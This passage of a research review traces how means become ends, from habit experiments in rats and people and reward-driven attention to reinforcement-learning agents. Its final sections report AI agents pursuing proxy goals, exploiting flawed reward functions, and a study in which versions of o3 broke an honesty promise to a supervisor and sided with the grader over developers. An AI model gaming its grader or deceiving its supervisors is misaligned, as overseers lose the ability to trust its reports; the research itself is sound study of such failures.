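Later experiments with rats gave mixed results on overtraining. In the 1980s, Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla reported results that conflicted with Adams's. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats still worked less for devalued alcohol after at least 100 training sessions, although individuals varied. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats responded to devaluation after 16 sessions but not after 2 or 8, almost the reverse of Adams's pattern.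 So the amount of training alone doesn't determine whether a rat forms a habit.

### Failures to produce habits in people

When de Wit and colleagues published their work in 2018, only one experiment had shown that overtraining could produce habits in people. In that 2009 experiment, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press buttons for snacks, then let them eat one of the snacks until they were sick of it. Afterwards, people who had trained for three days reduced their pressing for that snack less than people who had trained for one.

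De Wit and colleagues tried five times to show such an effect. The last two attempts closely copied Tricomi's procedure.

| What people worked for | People | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a shock | 74 | 2 trials per cue | 33 trials per cue |
| Avoiding a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per cue | 48 or 96 trials per cue |
| Pictures of coins | 43 | 32 trials per cue | 160 trials per cue |
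| Snacks, New York | 64 | about 1,900 presses | about 8,600 presses |
| Snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | about 2,100 presses | about 11,400 presses |

None of the experiments showed that longer training produced stronger habits. In the shock experiment, people reduced their pressing by 74% on the side where the experimenters had disconnected the electrode and by 2% on the other side. One comparison in the noise experiment suggested that training might have an effect, but the effect didn't appear in people who had trained twice as long.

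These results count against the idea that up to three days of successful practice are enough to entrench an action in a healthy adult. They don't show that people lack habits. Some participants kept responding for the worthless outcomes, especially in the snack experiments, but longer training didn't make this more common. De Wit and colleagues suggest that people may form habits but easily override them when paying attention. Three days in a laboratory may also be too short, since in a diary study they cite, people took 66 days on average to form an everyday habit, and some took as long as 254.

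*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a later attempt that did succeed, using a game that people played on their phones during daily life. Longer training made them less sensitive to devaluation. But people who engaged more with the game, and so had more practice and more rewards, were more likely to keep adjusting their behaviour to its purpose. The opposite would be expected if past reward entrenched actions directly.

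In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025), a conflict test, in which responding prevents the reward, did not detect habits.

In a recent mouse study, *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, mice learned more from each reward when the rewards came further apart. Over a fixed period, the total amount they learned about a cue didn't depend on how many times they experienced the cue and reward together. The finding is about cues, but if habits work similarly, thousands of presses in a few sessions may strengthen a habit much less than the same number spread over a year. It also challenges the simple version of the tone example, in which every trial has the same learning rate.

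### Crediting the right cause

The tone, the light and the food always come in the same order, with nothing else in between. In ordinary life, people do many things before a reward arrives, and the brain has to work out which of them led to it. Part of this work seems to depend on the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes.

In *Neural mechanisms of credit assignment for delayed outcomes during contingent learning*, Witkowski, Rondot and colleagues (2025) scanned the brains of 20 people as they learned which of two shapes was more likely to win each of two gift cards. In the easier condition, each outcome resulted from the latest choice. In the harder one, people made another choice before they saw the outcome of the first, so they had to credit the earlier choice rather than the latest one.

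The researchers trained a program to tell from brain activity which shape had caused the outcome on the screen. In the easier condition, the program could do this from activity in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex and the hippocampus, an area important for memory. The brain seems to recall the cause when its result appears, which would allow it to connect the two.

In the harder condition, the program at first found no such signal. But the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, carried information about the choice whose outcome was still pending. The clearer this information was, the more clearly the choice showed up in the other two areas once its outcome appeared.

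Scans can't show that these areas cause accurate learning, and the researchers told participants which choice had produced each outcome. Earlier experiments with macaques give better evidence of causation. After damage to the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, the monkeys partly credited rewards to choices that had not produced them.

Such mistakes can make a useless action look valuable, like the parasite in a classifier system, and might also keep an old action going after it stops working. Suppose a monkey used to get juice by choosing a blue picture but now gets it only by choosing a red one. If some of the credit for the red picture's juice goes to the blue picture, the monkey may sometimes still choose blue. In the lever example, the value faded because the food stopped, but here the juice keeps coming, so misplaced credit could support the old action indefinitely.

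### Byrnes on means and ends in the brain

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI that works like a brain, thinks the brain has no deep division between instrumental and final preferences. In his account, one part of the brain comes up with thoughts and plans. Another part learns to predict how good each one will turn out to be, and also predicts bodily reactions such as salivating. Innate circuits then use these predictions to keep or drop the thought. When something good happens, most of the credit goes to whatever thought is active then. The brain makes the same calculation whether a thought appeals as a means or as an end.

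Byrnes gives the example of his first smartphone. At first he took it out only because he wanted to check Twitter. After a while, his brain assigned credit to reaching for the phone itself, and he began to take it out without knowing why. Byrnes calls this the change from an instrumental behaviour to an instrumental preference.

Byrnes also mentions a survey in which some people, but not others, cared whether beautiful things exist even if nobody would ever see them. He expects that some people would have to stop and think before saying whether they care. If the brain kept a separate list of final goals, they could presumably answer more easily.

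This is weak evidence, because people may have final goals that they can't readily describe. The devaluation experiments also show that people can keep track of what an action is for, since most stopped pressing the pedal once they knew it no longer protected them. Byrnes's account allows for this, because a plan such as "press the pedal to avoid the shock" includes its purpose and so loses its appeal when the shock is gone. Only a preference for pressing itself would remain.

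Byrnes's account explains how a means can come to feel like an end, but not why it would keep feeling like one. If his phone stopped showing him anything interesting, the value of reaching for it should fade, as the tone's value did. But he also suggests that credit works on a "finders keepers" basis. Once the brain predicts a reward well, no prediction error remains to drive further learning, so the first good explanation tends to keep the credit. This is closely related to blocking.

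It could keep a means in use after something else has made it unnecessary. Suppose a woman drinks herbal tea every night because it once helped her sleep. She later moves to a quieter street, where she would sleep well without the tea, but she keeps drinking it. She sleeps about as well as she expects to, so there is no prediction error to correct, and the tea keeps the credit for her sleep. She would have to skip it for a few nights to find out that she no longer needs it.

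### Motivation drift and representation drift

Whether AI designers should copy this part of the brain depends on which kind of change they worry about more. Herd, Read and colleagues describe four kinds in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, two of which can happen through ordinary learning. *Motivation drift* is a change in what an agent wants, as when someone learns to like mushrooms. *Representation drift* is a change in how the agent understands the world, which can alter how it applies an unchanged goal. For example, someone who wants to protect pets may decide that cows count as pets too. In the other two kinds, the agent deliberately edits its own motivations or its picture of the world so that its goals are easier to satisfy.

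Herd and colleagues argue that motivation drift happens in people because things that predict reward become rewarding in themselves. This lets people learn to want new things quickly, but it also leads them to put effort into hobbies like stamp collecting while their neighbours go hungry. The obvious remedy for an AI is to hard-wire its goals. It would then have to predict each time whether an action serves those goals, and the actions themselves could never become goals.

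But then the AI's behavior depends entirely on how it interprets its hard-wired goals. An AI with the goal of making people happy might start with ordinary methods, then learn more about the brain and conclude that forcing heroin on people works better. Herd and colleagues think people have some protection against this. They give the example of a Christian who loses her faith but still believes in helping the poor. Helping was once a way to follow God's word and reach heaven, but it has become rewarding in itself, so she still values it after her beliefs change.

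This protection is a form of entrenchment, since the subgoal outlasts its parent goal. Mill welcomed the same effect in people who come to love virtue for itself. But the effect doesn't favour good subgoals over bad ones. People who helped the poor or persecuted heretics in order to get into heaven may carry on after they lose that goal.

The strength of this protection is also uncertain. Herd and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis, and the former Christian may have other reasons for helping, such as friendship or sympathy. In the laboratory, most people quickly give up a practised action when they learn that it is pointless. Those experiments don't refute the hypothesis, because decades of charity are very different from an hour of pressing pedals. But they make it risky to assume that an AI's learned values would survive a major change in its beliefs just because the AI had often acted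 on those values.

Hard-wired goals also pose a practical problem, because predicting the full consequences of every action takes far more computation than using a stored value, and an AI also has to choose what to think about. Herd and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the AI uses stored values to guide its thoughts and full predictions to choose its actions.

This should work better against displacement than against milder entrenchment. The AI would reject a plan that it predicted would harm its main goal. But it can evaluate only the plans it thinks of, and its stored values would keep directing its attention to whatever has been useful before. If its attention kept going to new ways to save money, it might choose the best of them without ever considering whether it had saved enough.

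Designers facing this trade-off have more than two options. Byrnes has suggested that an AI might keep a record of how each thing it values came to be valuable. If the original reason for a value disappeared, the AI could ask a person whether to keep the value. That would help with both the former Christian's charity and the persecutor's zeal. Herd and colleagues think such checks are wise but don't fully solve the problem, because as the AI learns, it could misinterpret an instruction to ask before doing anything a person might not like.

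## Human attention and commitment to a chosen goal

Herd and colleagues suggested letting stored values guide an AI's attention, and human attention works partly this way. Things that used to earn people money can keep drawing their eyes after the payments stop, and people who have chosen a goal tend to overlook the alternatives.

### A colour that used to pay

*Value-driven attentional capture* occurs when something irrelevant draws a person's attention because it once signalled a reward. The standard experiment is from *Value-driven attentional capture* (Anderson, Laurent and Yantis, 2011). In training, 26 people searched displays of coloured shapes for a red or green one and reported whether the line inside it was vertical or horizontal. For half of them, a correct answer about a red target earned 5 cents 80% of the time and 1 cent otherwise, and the odds were reversed for green. For the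 other half, the colours were swapped. Nobody explained the payments, so people had to learn them over 1,008 trials.

Participants then did 480 trials in which they looked for the one shape that differed from the other five, and they earned nothing. The target was never red or green, and the experimenters told them to ignore colour, but on half the trials one of the other shapes was red or green. A second group of 24 people did a shorter version for double the pay, and 19 of them came back 4 to 21 days later to repeat the test without more training.

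| Response time in milliseconds | Neither colour shown | Low-reward colour shown | High-reward colour shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1,008 training trials | 665 | 673 | 681 |
| After 240 training trials | 667 | 675 | 682 |
| 4 to 21 days later | 614 | 624 | 630 |

The high-reward colour slowed people by about 16 milliseconds each time. It seems to have drawn their attention to its location. People took 66 milliseconds longer to respond when the next target appeared where that colour had just been than when it appeared elsewhere. This delay is typical when people have recently shifted their attention away from a place.

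During training, looking for red was a subgoal of earning money. Red kept drawing attention after it no longer earned money, so this is a small but clear case of entrenchment. The delay was only about 2% of the response time, and people made no more errors than before. The result doesn't show that anyone had come to want red. Experimenters could test that by checking whether people would work or pay to see the colour when it led to nothing else.

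Cues that once signalled a reward may disrupt larger tasks too. In *Reward-associated distractors can harm cognitive performance* (Rusz, Bijleveld and Kompier, 2018), people did mental arithmetic while irrelevant cues appeared. In the first experiment, they did worse when the cues had previously signalled money. In the second, they did worse only when those cues appeared early in the task.

### How robust the effect is

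*Reward can modulate attentional capture, independent of top-down set* describes the objection that practice alone might explain the capture, since participants in the original experiment had searched for red and green about a thousand times. Anderson and colleagues had tried to rule this out by training ten more people for a flat fee of $25. Neither colour slowed these people afterwards, though ten is a small group. *Pavlovian reward learning underlies value driven attentional capture* provides further evidence against the practice explanation. Its training did not require people to shift their attention to the rewarded colours, yet those colours slowed them later.

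However, attention during training still matters. In *The role of selective attention in value-modulated attentional capture* (Garre-Frutos, Vadillo and colleagues, 2026), 153 people looked for a diamond among circles. On most trials one circle was coloured, and one of the two possible colours meant that the points for that trial were multiplied by ten. Every so often, half of the participants had to report the colour of the circle they had just seen, and the other half its location. The high-value colour slowed the first group by 10.4 milliseconds more than the low-value colour did. In the second group the difference was 1.2 milliseconds, which could easily have been due to chance.

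This may explain some failed replications. Failing and Theeuwes found the effect in four experiments in which they told people what the colours meant, but not when they left out that explanation. Garre-Frutos and colleagues combined their own results with those of earlier, very similar experiments. The average slowing was 12.4 milliseconds when instructions or the task directed people to the colour, and 2.2 milliseconds when nothing did. In Anderson's training, everyone attended to colour because it identified the target. Byrnes's view that credit goes mostly to the active thought would predict such a difference.

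Rusz, Le Pelley and colleagues, in *Reward-Driven Distraction*, found an average effect of 0.35 standard deviations across many kinds of task. With an effect of that size, about 64% of people would be slower with the rewarded distractor, compared with 50% if it made no difference. The effect is real but modest, so an experimenter could easily miss it in a small group.

Evidence is mixed on how long a stimulus keeps capturing attention after it stops being rewarded. Garre-Frutos and colleagues cite studies in which capture persisted for weeks, and in one case for more than a year. In *Learned Value Magnifies Salience-Based Attentional Capture* (Anderson, Laurent and Yantis, 2011), which used distractors that already stood out, the extra slowing for distractors once paired with a large reward disappeared over several hundred unrewarded trials. *The persistence of value-driven attention capture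 is task-dependent* (Milner, MacLean and Giesbrecht, 2023) reports five experiments that tested people a week after training, in which the task determined whether capture persisted.

### Changing what the colour is worth

In the original experiment, the rewards stopped. Le, Watson and Le Pelley (2024), in *Effects of outcome revaluation on attentional prioritisation of reward-related stimuli*, ran something closer to a devaluation test. Participants earned a fruit by looking quickly at a diamond. The colour of one of the circles on the screen showed whether the fruit was a lemon or a banana, and one fruit was worth 500 points and the other 10. If participants looked at the coloured circle first, they lost the fruit. They still looked at the 500-point colour more often than at the 10-point colour, even though this lost them more points.

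After 384 trials, the experimenters told 51 people that both fruits were now worth 10 points. Everyone understood the change, but they kept looking more at the colour that used to signal 500 points. Seeing which fruit they had won on each trial made no difference. The same thing happened when another 55 people learned that both fruits were now worth 500 points.

A third experiment swapped the two values. People who knew about the swap but didn't see which fruit they had won no longer clearly favoured either colour. Those who saw the fruit began to favour the newly valuable colour, most clearly in their fastest eye movements. Le and colleagues suggest that updating attention takes effort, which people make only when one outcome is worth more than the other. On this view, the old priorities persisted in the first two experiments because changing them wasn't worth the effort.

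In one respect, though, this is a weaker case of entrenchment than Anderson's. Looking for red had helped in Anderson's training, but looking at the coloured circle had never earned anyone a reward. The colour came to attract attention because it accompanied reward, much as a parasite gains strength in a classifier system.

### Choosing a goal and being engaged in it

A colour can draw someone's attention involuntarily, but people also direct their attention by choosing what to do. *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues, 2014) proposes that the brain values things differently before and after such a choice. During *goal selection*, it carefully weighs the costs and benefits of the options. Once a goal is *engaged*, progress towards it becomes the main source of value, and each step forward releases dopamine and reinforces whatever produced that step.

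In their example, someone may find it hard to decide which of many urgent jobs to start, then spend hours playing computer solitaire without asking whether it is worth doing. Similarly, people choose a film carefully but seldom walk out of a bad one.

O'Reilly and colleagues also describe two limits on this. If progress stalls for long enough, the person feels bad and reconsiders, usually changing the plan before giving up the goal. The brain also keeps a more balanced record of how worthwhile the activity is, which affects the next choice but not the current one. An active goal can therefore outlast its usefulness, but only until the next time the person chooses. O'Reilly and colleagues think active goals probably last for hours or perhaps a few days, so this mechanism could explain short-term persistence better than lifelong behavior such as a miser's saving.

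The proposal rests partly on everyday observation and on a computer model, so it needs direct tests. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly (2025) review several in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*. In one, Chu and Schulz asked adults and children to choose between two goals, and revealed the costs either before or after the choice. People who learned the costs after choosing tended to stay with their goal, although they had not yet spent anything on it. Sunk costs, meaning time or money already spent that can't be recovered, therefore can't fully explain commitment.

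In a 2024 experiment by Holton and colleagues, participants worked step by step towards a goal they had chosen. As they went, they saw the values of their goal and the alternatives, which changed independently. Sometimes switching would have been better. But the further people got, the less the value of the alternatives affected their decisions or how long they took to decide, though they remained sensitive to falls in the value of their own goal.

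The experimenters also tested what people noticed when they weren't making a decision, and participants who were more committed to their goals were worse at reporting visual details connected with the alternatives. Holton and colleagues concluded that the *ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, supports commitment through selective attention. O'Reilly and colleagues had named the same region as one that represents goals people care about. The correlation between commitment and attention doesn't show whether being committed makes people overlook alternatives or overlooking them keeps people committed.

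### When it pays to be stubborn

Holton and colleagues argue that commitment can look irrational in a short laboratory task and still be a good policy in life. Someone who decides in the morning to make lasagne can ignore other recipes and spend her effort on planning the shopping. If she has asked a housemate to buy the pasta, changing her mind would waste his time as well. Commitment also helps her resist temptation when she passes a takeaway restaurant that evening.

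The saving can be large enough to justify some delay in dropping a goal. Suppose a person reviews a goal every *n* days and each review costs *c*. There is a small probability *p* per day that the goal loses its purpose, and pursuing it after that wastes *L* a day. On average, a goal that becomes pointless stays in place for half the interval between reviews, so the total cost per day is roughly

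*c*/*n* + *pLn*/2

This is lowest when *n* = √(2*c*/(*pL*)). If a review takes half an hour, *p* is 1%, and a pointless goal wastes an hour a day, the best interval is 10 days. Reviews and wasted effort then together take about 6 minutes a day, compared with about 30 for a daily review. Even with the best interval, the person will typically pursue a pointless goal for five days before noticing. If reviews took a hundredth of the time, she should hold them ten times as often.

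This argument justifies reviewing a goal rarely, but not never reviewing it. According to *Rubicon models*, people stop considering alternatives once they have chosen a goal. Holton and colleagues point out that such theories have trouble explaining how anyone gives up. They suggest that people monitor the current goal and reconsider it when it falls below a stored standard, such as an expected rate of progress. Animals seem to use a similar rule when they leave a patch of food that yields less than the area's average.

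Such a rule takes little effort to apply and catches goals that are failing, but it can miss a goal that is going well but no longer serves a purpose. A miser's savings, for example, may grow exactly on schedule. Checking progress against the subgoal's own standard is a form of local credit, and it has the weakness that Minsky's salesman illustrates.

This matters more for another benefit that Holton and colleagues describe. Some values are too abstract to guide action from moment to moment, so people adopt a concrete goal that produces its own feelings of reward. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, people may play football for exercise or company, but during the match they try to win, which directs them better than constantly thinking about their health would. Holton and colleagues accept that people may then carry on when the goal no longer serves the original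 values. For example, an injured player may stay on the pitch, which is displacement if he plays for his health.

It isn't clear how well people adjust their commitment in response to these costs and benefits. The adaptive account predicts more commitment where temptations are common or information is hard to get, but Holton and colleagues leave testing this to future research. They also leave open how commitment to a subgoal relates to commitment to the goal above it.

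### Preferring the goal with the most progress

In *Building agency*, a Caltech doctoral thesis, Aenugu (2027) measures how much people favour a goal because it has gone well so far. Participants collected tokens with pictures of cats, hats or cars. Seven of a kind made a suit, which earned 10 points. In a typical block of 30 rounds, one kind of token arrived 80% of the time when a participant tried for it, and the other two arrived 20% of the time. The easiest kind changed in the next block. Participants could switch goals freely and kept all their tokens, so switching never erased their progress.

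Staying with the fullest suit is sometimes sensible. Suppose a player has six car tokens and no cats, and cats are now easier to collect. He should need 5 rounds on average to finish the cars and about 9 to complete a suit of cats, so he should stay with cars. But if he has five cars and two cats, he needs about 10 rounds to finish the cars and only 6 to finish the cats, so he should switch.

To separate good reasons for choosing the fullest suit from bad ones, Aenugu built a program that estimated how soon each suit would be finished and chose the quickest. Its choice differed from the fullest suit in about 40% of rounds. In those rounds, people chose the fullest suit more often than the program's choice, even when the difference in odds was greatest. They also completed fewer suits than the program did.

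Aenugu explains this with *goal momentum*, which combines how much progress a person has made toward a goal with how fast they have been progressing. Because momentum builds up over many rounds, it stays high for a while after progress slows. It predicted people's choices better than the other explanations Aenugu tested, and in a later experiment it also accounted for persistence with subgoals.

This comes close to showing directly that people allocate effort by past usefulness. Aenugu argues that the policy may still be reasonable, because momentum is an easily computed estimate of how long a goal will take to finish. But every suit was worth the same 10 points, so the favoured goal never became worthless. The task shows that past progress slows people's response to better opportunities. A test of entrenchment would have to make one kind of suit worthless and see whether people still worked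 to finish a nearly complete one.

### Selfish goals and the currency of reward

Huang and Bargh (2014) take the independence of goals further in *The Selfish Goal*. They propose that goals, many of them unconscious, drive a person's behaviour, and that an active goal, as if it were selfish, shapes thoughts and actions to bring about its own completion, whether or not this is good for the person. This would explain why people behave inconsistently, since different goals control their behaviour at different times.

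The model is named after Richard Dawkins's selfish gene, but a goal that promotes its own completion, unlike a gene that promotes its own survival, should end when it succeeds. The model could therefore explain displacement while a goal is active, such as when someone works through an illness to finish a report. It could explain a pursuit that never stops only if the goal can't be completed, as in Allport's examples of science and craft.

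Ainslie (2014), in *Selfish goals must compete for the common currency of reward*, agrees that behaviour comes from competing processes with no central self in charge, but objects that Huang and Bargh don't explain what makes one goal win. Genes spread because they help organisms survive and reproduce, but their model has no equivalent for goals. They rely mostly on *priming*, in which something in the surroundings activates a goal, and don't explain why some surroundings prime more strongly than others. Ainslie argues that reward determines which goal wins. He notes that unhealthy habits respond poorly to hypnosis, and that hypnotists can't make people do things they find repugnant, so suggestion seems unable to override incentives.

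He also has an explanation for why conflicting goals keep returning. People discount delayed rewards *hyperbolically*, which in its simplest form means that a reward *A* after a delay *D* has a present value of

*A*/(1 + *kD*)

where *k* measures impatience. Suppose the lasagne is worth 100 at 8 pm, the takeaway is worth 50 at 6 pm, and *k* is 1 per hour. At 8 in the morning the lasagne is worth 7.7 and the takeaway 4.5. At 6 pm the takeaway is worth 50 and the lasagne only 33. The short-term goal wins each evening without any power to promote itself. Ainslie adds that people can resist by treating tonight's choice as a test case for every later evening, which puts the value of many future dinners on the side of the lasagne.

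If Ainslie is right, a subgoal that has lost its purpose must still be producing some reward, and it should fade when that reward ends. This constraint is useful, but it is weaker if pursuing a goal generates reward by itself. O'Reilly and colleagues think that progress towards any engaged goal does so, and Ainslie also accepts that people can reward themselves. A goal could then supply some of the reward it competes for, like a rule that influences its own score. Ainslie suggests that hyperbolic discounting could limit this self-generated reward. But without an independent measure of it, almost any persistent behaviour can be made to fit the theory.

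### Whether neural patterns compete to hold attention

A more speculative hypothesis applies the same suspected loop to patterns of brain activity, with attention itself as the reward. Attention strengthens the patterns it falls on, so patterns that hold attention better should grow stronger, whether or not they help the person. Over time, these patterns might activate related ones that support them in return, and suppress signals that would make the person stop and reconsider.

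This kind of selection would require lasting differences in how well patterns hold attention, and those differences would have to affect which patterns grow. None of the experiments above tested this directly, but two results count against a simple version of the idea. Anderson's ten unrewarded participants attended to red and green for 1,008 trials, and neither colour captured their attention later. In the 2024 experiment by Holton and colleagues, people ignored good news about the alternatives but still noticed bad news about their own goal, although they should have missed both if the pattern had been selected only for holding attention.

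A better test would make two colours pay equally during training but make one flicker to hold attention longer. The experimenters would then remove the flicker and the payments. If the colour that had flickered still captured more attention than the other, holding attention would have strengthened its pull beyond what the reward explains. Showing that patterns suppress reconsideration would require a separate test, in which the experimenters could pay people to review their goals at set times and make the reviews almost effortless. If people avoid reviews mainly because they take effort, the avoidance should disappear. If it persisted, and grew with practice at a task whose rewards stayed the same, the hypothesis would deserve more attention.

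## Reinforcement-learning agents that treat a means as an end

It is easier to check whether a means has become an end for a *reinforcement learning* agent than for a person. Such an agent is a program that learns by receiving a numerical reward for good results. Researchers choose the rewards, and they can save copies of the agent during training and compare them later. Nobody can list everything that has ever rewarded a person, so it is hard to tell how a human motive began.

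### What reward strengthens

A neural network's weights determine how likely it is to take each action. During training, the network tries many actions, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make actions that preceded a success more likely. This also strengthens the computation that produced those actions. If a game-playing network chose its route by heading for the nearest key and then won, it will be more likely to head for keys next time.

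A common method for language models is *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and an automated *grader* scores them. The algorithm then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

A behaviour has to occur before training can reinforce it, so the suspected loop operates here too. Suppose a network chooses between two behaviours, and the better one has probability *q*. In the simplest form of this training, *q* grows on average at a rate proportional to

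*q*²(1 − *q*)²

A better behaviour that starts at 1% probability takes about 8 times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 10%, and one that starts at 0.1% takes about 76 times as long. This advantage for behaviours that start out more likely is one form of the "rich-get-richer dynamics" that Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* sets out to illustrate.

But training spreads the effects of past success across all the weights, whereas OpenCog and NARS keep a separate score for each subgoal while they run. Training therefore leaves no individual score that a tax or decay could lower. Once training ends, the weights usually stay fixed. If a subgoal becomes useless after that, it can fail repeatedly without the agent becoming less likely to pursue it, unless the agent also keeps notes on what worked.

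A useless habit can survive even during training if it doesn't lower the reward. If every answer in a GRPO group contains the same pointless step, the successful answers raise that step's probability, the unsuccessful ones lower it, and the two effects cancel out.

### Keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), trained agents to play a maze game containing keys and chests. An agent needed a key to open a chest. It was rewarded for each chest it opened but not for picking up keys. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

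In the test mazes, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although they could use only half of the keys. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displayed in the top right corner of the screen, and left the remaining chests unopened.

The agents may never have had the goal of opening chests. Keys were scarce in training, so picking up every one made sense, and an agent that pursued keys and opened chests when it came across them would have scored well too. Langosco and colleagues think the agents learned roughly this. If so, collecting spare keys only resembles entrenchment, and leaving chests closed to chase a picture of a key only resembles displacement.

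The keys were a means to what the designers wanted, but the agent may never have treated them as a means to anything. Copies of the agent saved during training could help show whether it did. If the early copies ignored spare keys and the later ones collected them, the agent probably came to treat a means as an end. If even the earliest competent copies collected spare keys, the agent had learned the wrong goal.

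*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the same game to explain why training may fail to correct the mistake. It compares the intended goal with a proxy goal that also rewards collecting keys. In most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, the two goals lead to similar behaviour. In most mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests, an agent that follows the proxy makes long detours and reaches the chests late.

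Suppose 1% of the training mazes have plenty of keys, and an agent that collects them all loses half its possible score there. Its average score falls by only about 0.5%, so training for average score does little to change this behavior. An agent's *regret* in a maze is the gap between its score and the best possible one. A *minimax regret* rule selects the agent whose largest regret is smallest, so the mazes where this agent loses half its score would determine how it compares with others. The rule can help only if training includes such mazes or can generate them.

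In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) later trained agents in more than 100 ways, on one or more tasks in sequence, and tested them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They identified salient features as a driving factor in how goals generalised. This fits the behaviour of the agents that chased the keys on display, which were easy to see but useless as targets.

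### Paying for the means

In the maze game, the reward was correct but the agents learned the wrong goal from it. Marklund and colleagues examine the opposite case, in which the agent does exactly what the reward function specifies, but that function rewards a means.

In their example, an agent moves between three states:

- The *common state* pays 0 per step. If the agent tries to move on, it succeeds with a small probability ε and otherwise remains there.
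- The *instrumental goal* costs 1 per step. Moving on from it always leads to the terminal goal.
- The *terminal goal* pays a large reward *M*, and the agent then returns to the common state.

The agent can stay in either of the first two states indefinitely, but not at the terminal goal.

Let *M* be 20 and ε be 0.001. An agent that always tries to move on spends an average of 1,000 steps in the common state, then one step at each goal. It gains 19 every 1,002 steps, or about 0.019 per step, which is the best possible result. An agent that goes to the instrumental goal and stays there gets −1 per step, which is the worst possible result.

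The instrumental goal has a reward of −1, but its value, which counts the rewards to come, is high because it is one step away from a reward of 20. Marklund and colleagues say that a reward function *conflates* reward and value if it is a mixture of the two:

*c* *r̂* + *k* = (1 − *β*)*r* + *βV*

Here *r* is the true reward, *V* is the value under the best policy, and *r̂* is the mistaken reward the agent receives. The constants *c* > 0 and *k* change the scale and starting point of the rewards but not which policy is best. The degree of conflation, *β*, is above 0 and at most 1.

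If the common state has a value of 0, a conflation of 10% gives these figures:

| State | True reward | Value | Mistaken reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 18.96 | 1.00 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 19.98 | 20.00 |

Under the mistaken reward, an agent that keeps moving gains about 21 every 1,002 steps, or 0.02 per step. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal gains about 1 per step, nearly 50 times as much. An agent that maximizes the mistaken reward therefore stays there and gets the worst possible true reward.

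With these numbers, the best policy changes when *β* passes about 5.1%. As ε gets smaller, the threshold approaches 1/*M*, so if the reward for the terminal goal were 1,000, a conflation of just over 0.1% could be enough. Marklund and colleagues prove more generally that, for any fixed minimum degree of conflation, however small, the agent will choose the worst policy if *M* is large enough and ε is small enough. Their proof assumes that *M* is above 9/*β*², or 900 for a conflation of 10%, but the example shows that 20 can be enough.

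The example requires that the agent can't return often to the state with the high reward, but can easily return to, or stay in, a state with high value and a reward well below average. If the agent could remain at the terminal goal, a small reward for the instrumental goal wouldn't make it leave. Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem in more complex environments, but their theorem covers only this one.

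### Where the mistaken reward comes from

Designers sometimes add rewards for progress on purpose, because an agent learns faster when rewards are frequent. They can also do so by mistake when they train a reward function on human choices. For example, people comparing two short clips of an agent's behaviour may prefer the one that ends in a more promising position, while the training method assumes that they are judging only the rewards within each clip.

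Marklund and colleagues prove that this misunderstanding can make the learned reward equal the value function up to a constant. This happens with unlimited data if people compare single steps from the same starting point and the comparisons link all the states. In the three-state example with ε at 0.001, the learned reward produces the worst policy as soon as *M* is slightly above 1. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value, which can still cause the problem.

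In a 2018 experiment by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, an agent playing the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* had to cross a ladder to get a key and finish the level, which ended the game. The learned reward function gave it reward for being at the top of the ladder, so it stayed there indefinitely.

Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A human therapist may ask a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute, then for longer and longer. If the reward function gives reward for each short success, and a cured patient stops coming, the AI gets more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever.

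In all these cases, the error is in the reward function, which rewards a human subgoal as if it were the final goal. The subgoal therefore becomes the agent's final goal, and the agent allocates its effort correctly for the reward it receives. Like the software staff who earned a bonus for each bug, it has no parent goal that the subgoal could outlive.

An agent that stores values internally needn't make this mistake. A learner that uses reward prediction errors also gives the instrumental goal a high value, but it counts the change in value from one step to the next, so it registers a gain when it reaches the goal and none while it stays there.

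In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist with a reward for moving closer to a target, and the cyclist learned to ride in circles. An equal penalty for moving away would have cancelled the reward over each full circle. In 1999 Andrew Ng and colleagues showed how to reward progress without changing which behaviour is best.

### Models that side with the grader

A grader is also a means, which developers use to estimate whether a language model did what they wanted, but training reinforces whatever behaviour scores well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They call this dependence *reward-seeking*.

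A model that does what its developers want is hard to distinguish from one that does what the grader rewards, because the two usually behave the same way. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the developers and the grader wanted different things. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. For the other copy, the preferences were swapped.

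They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved early and late in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest with its supervisor. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
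|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by about 68 in the late one. The choice was often explicit in the late version's reasoning.

A second test used style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions tended to side more with the grader against users or developers. When the documents set other authorities, such as users and developers, against each other, the preference changed much less. The training therefore seems to have made the model more sensitive to graders in particular.

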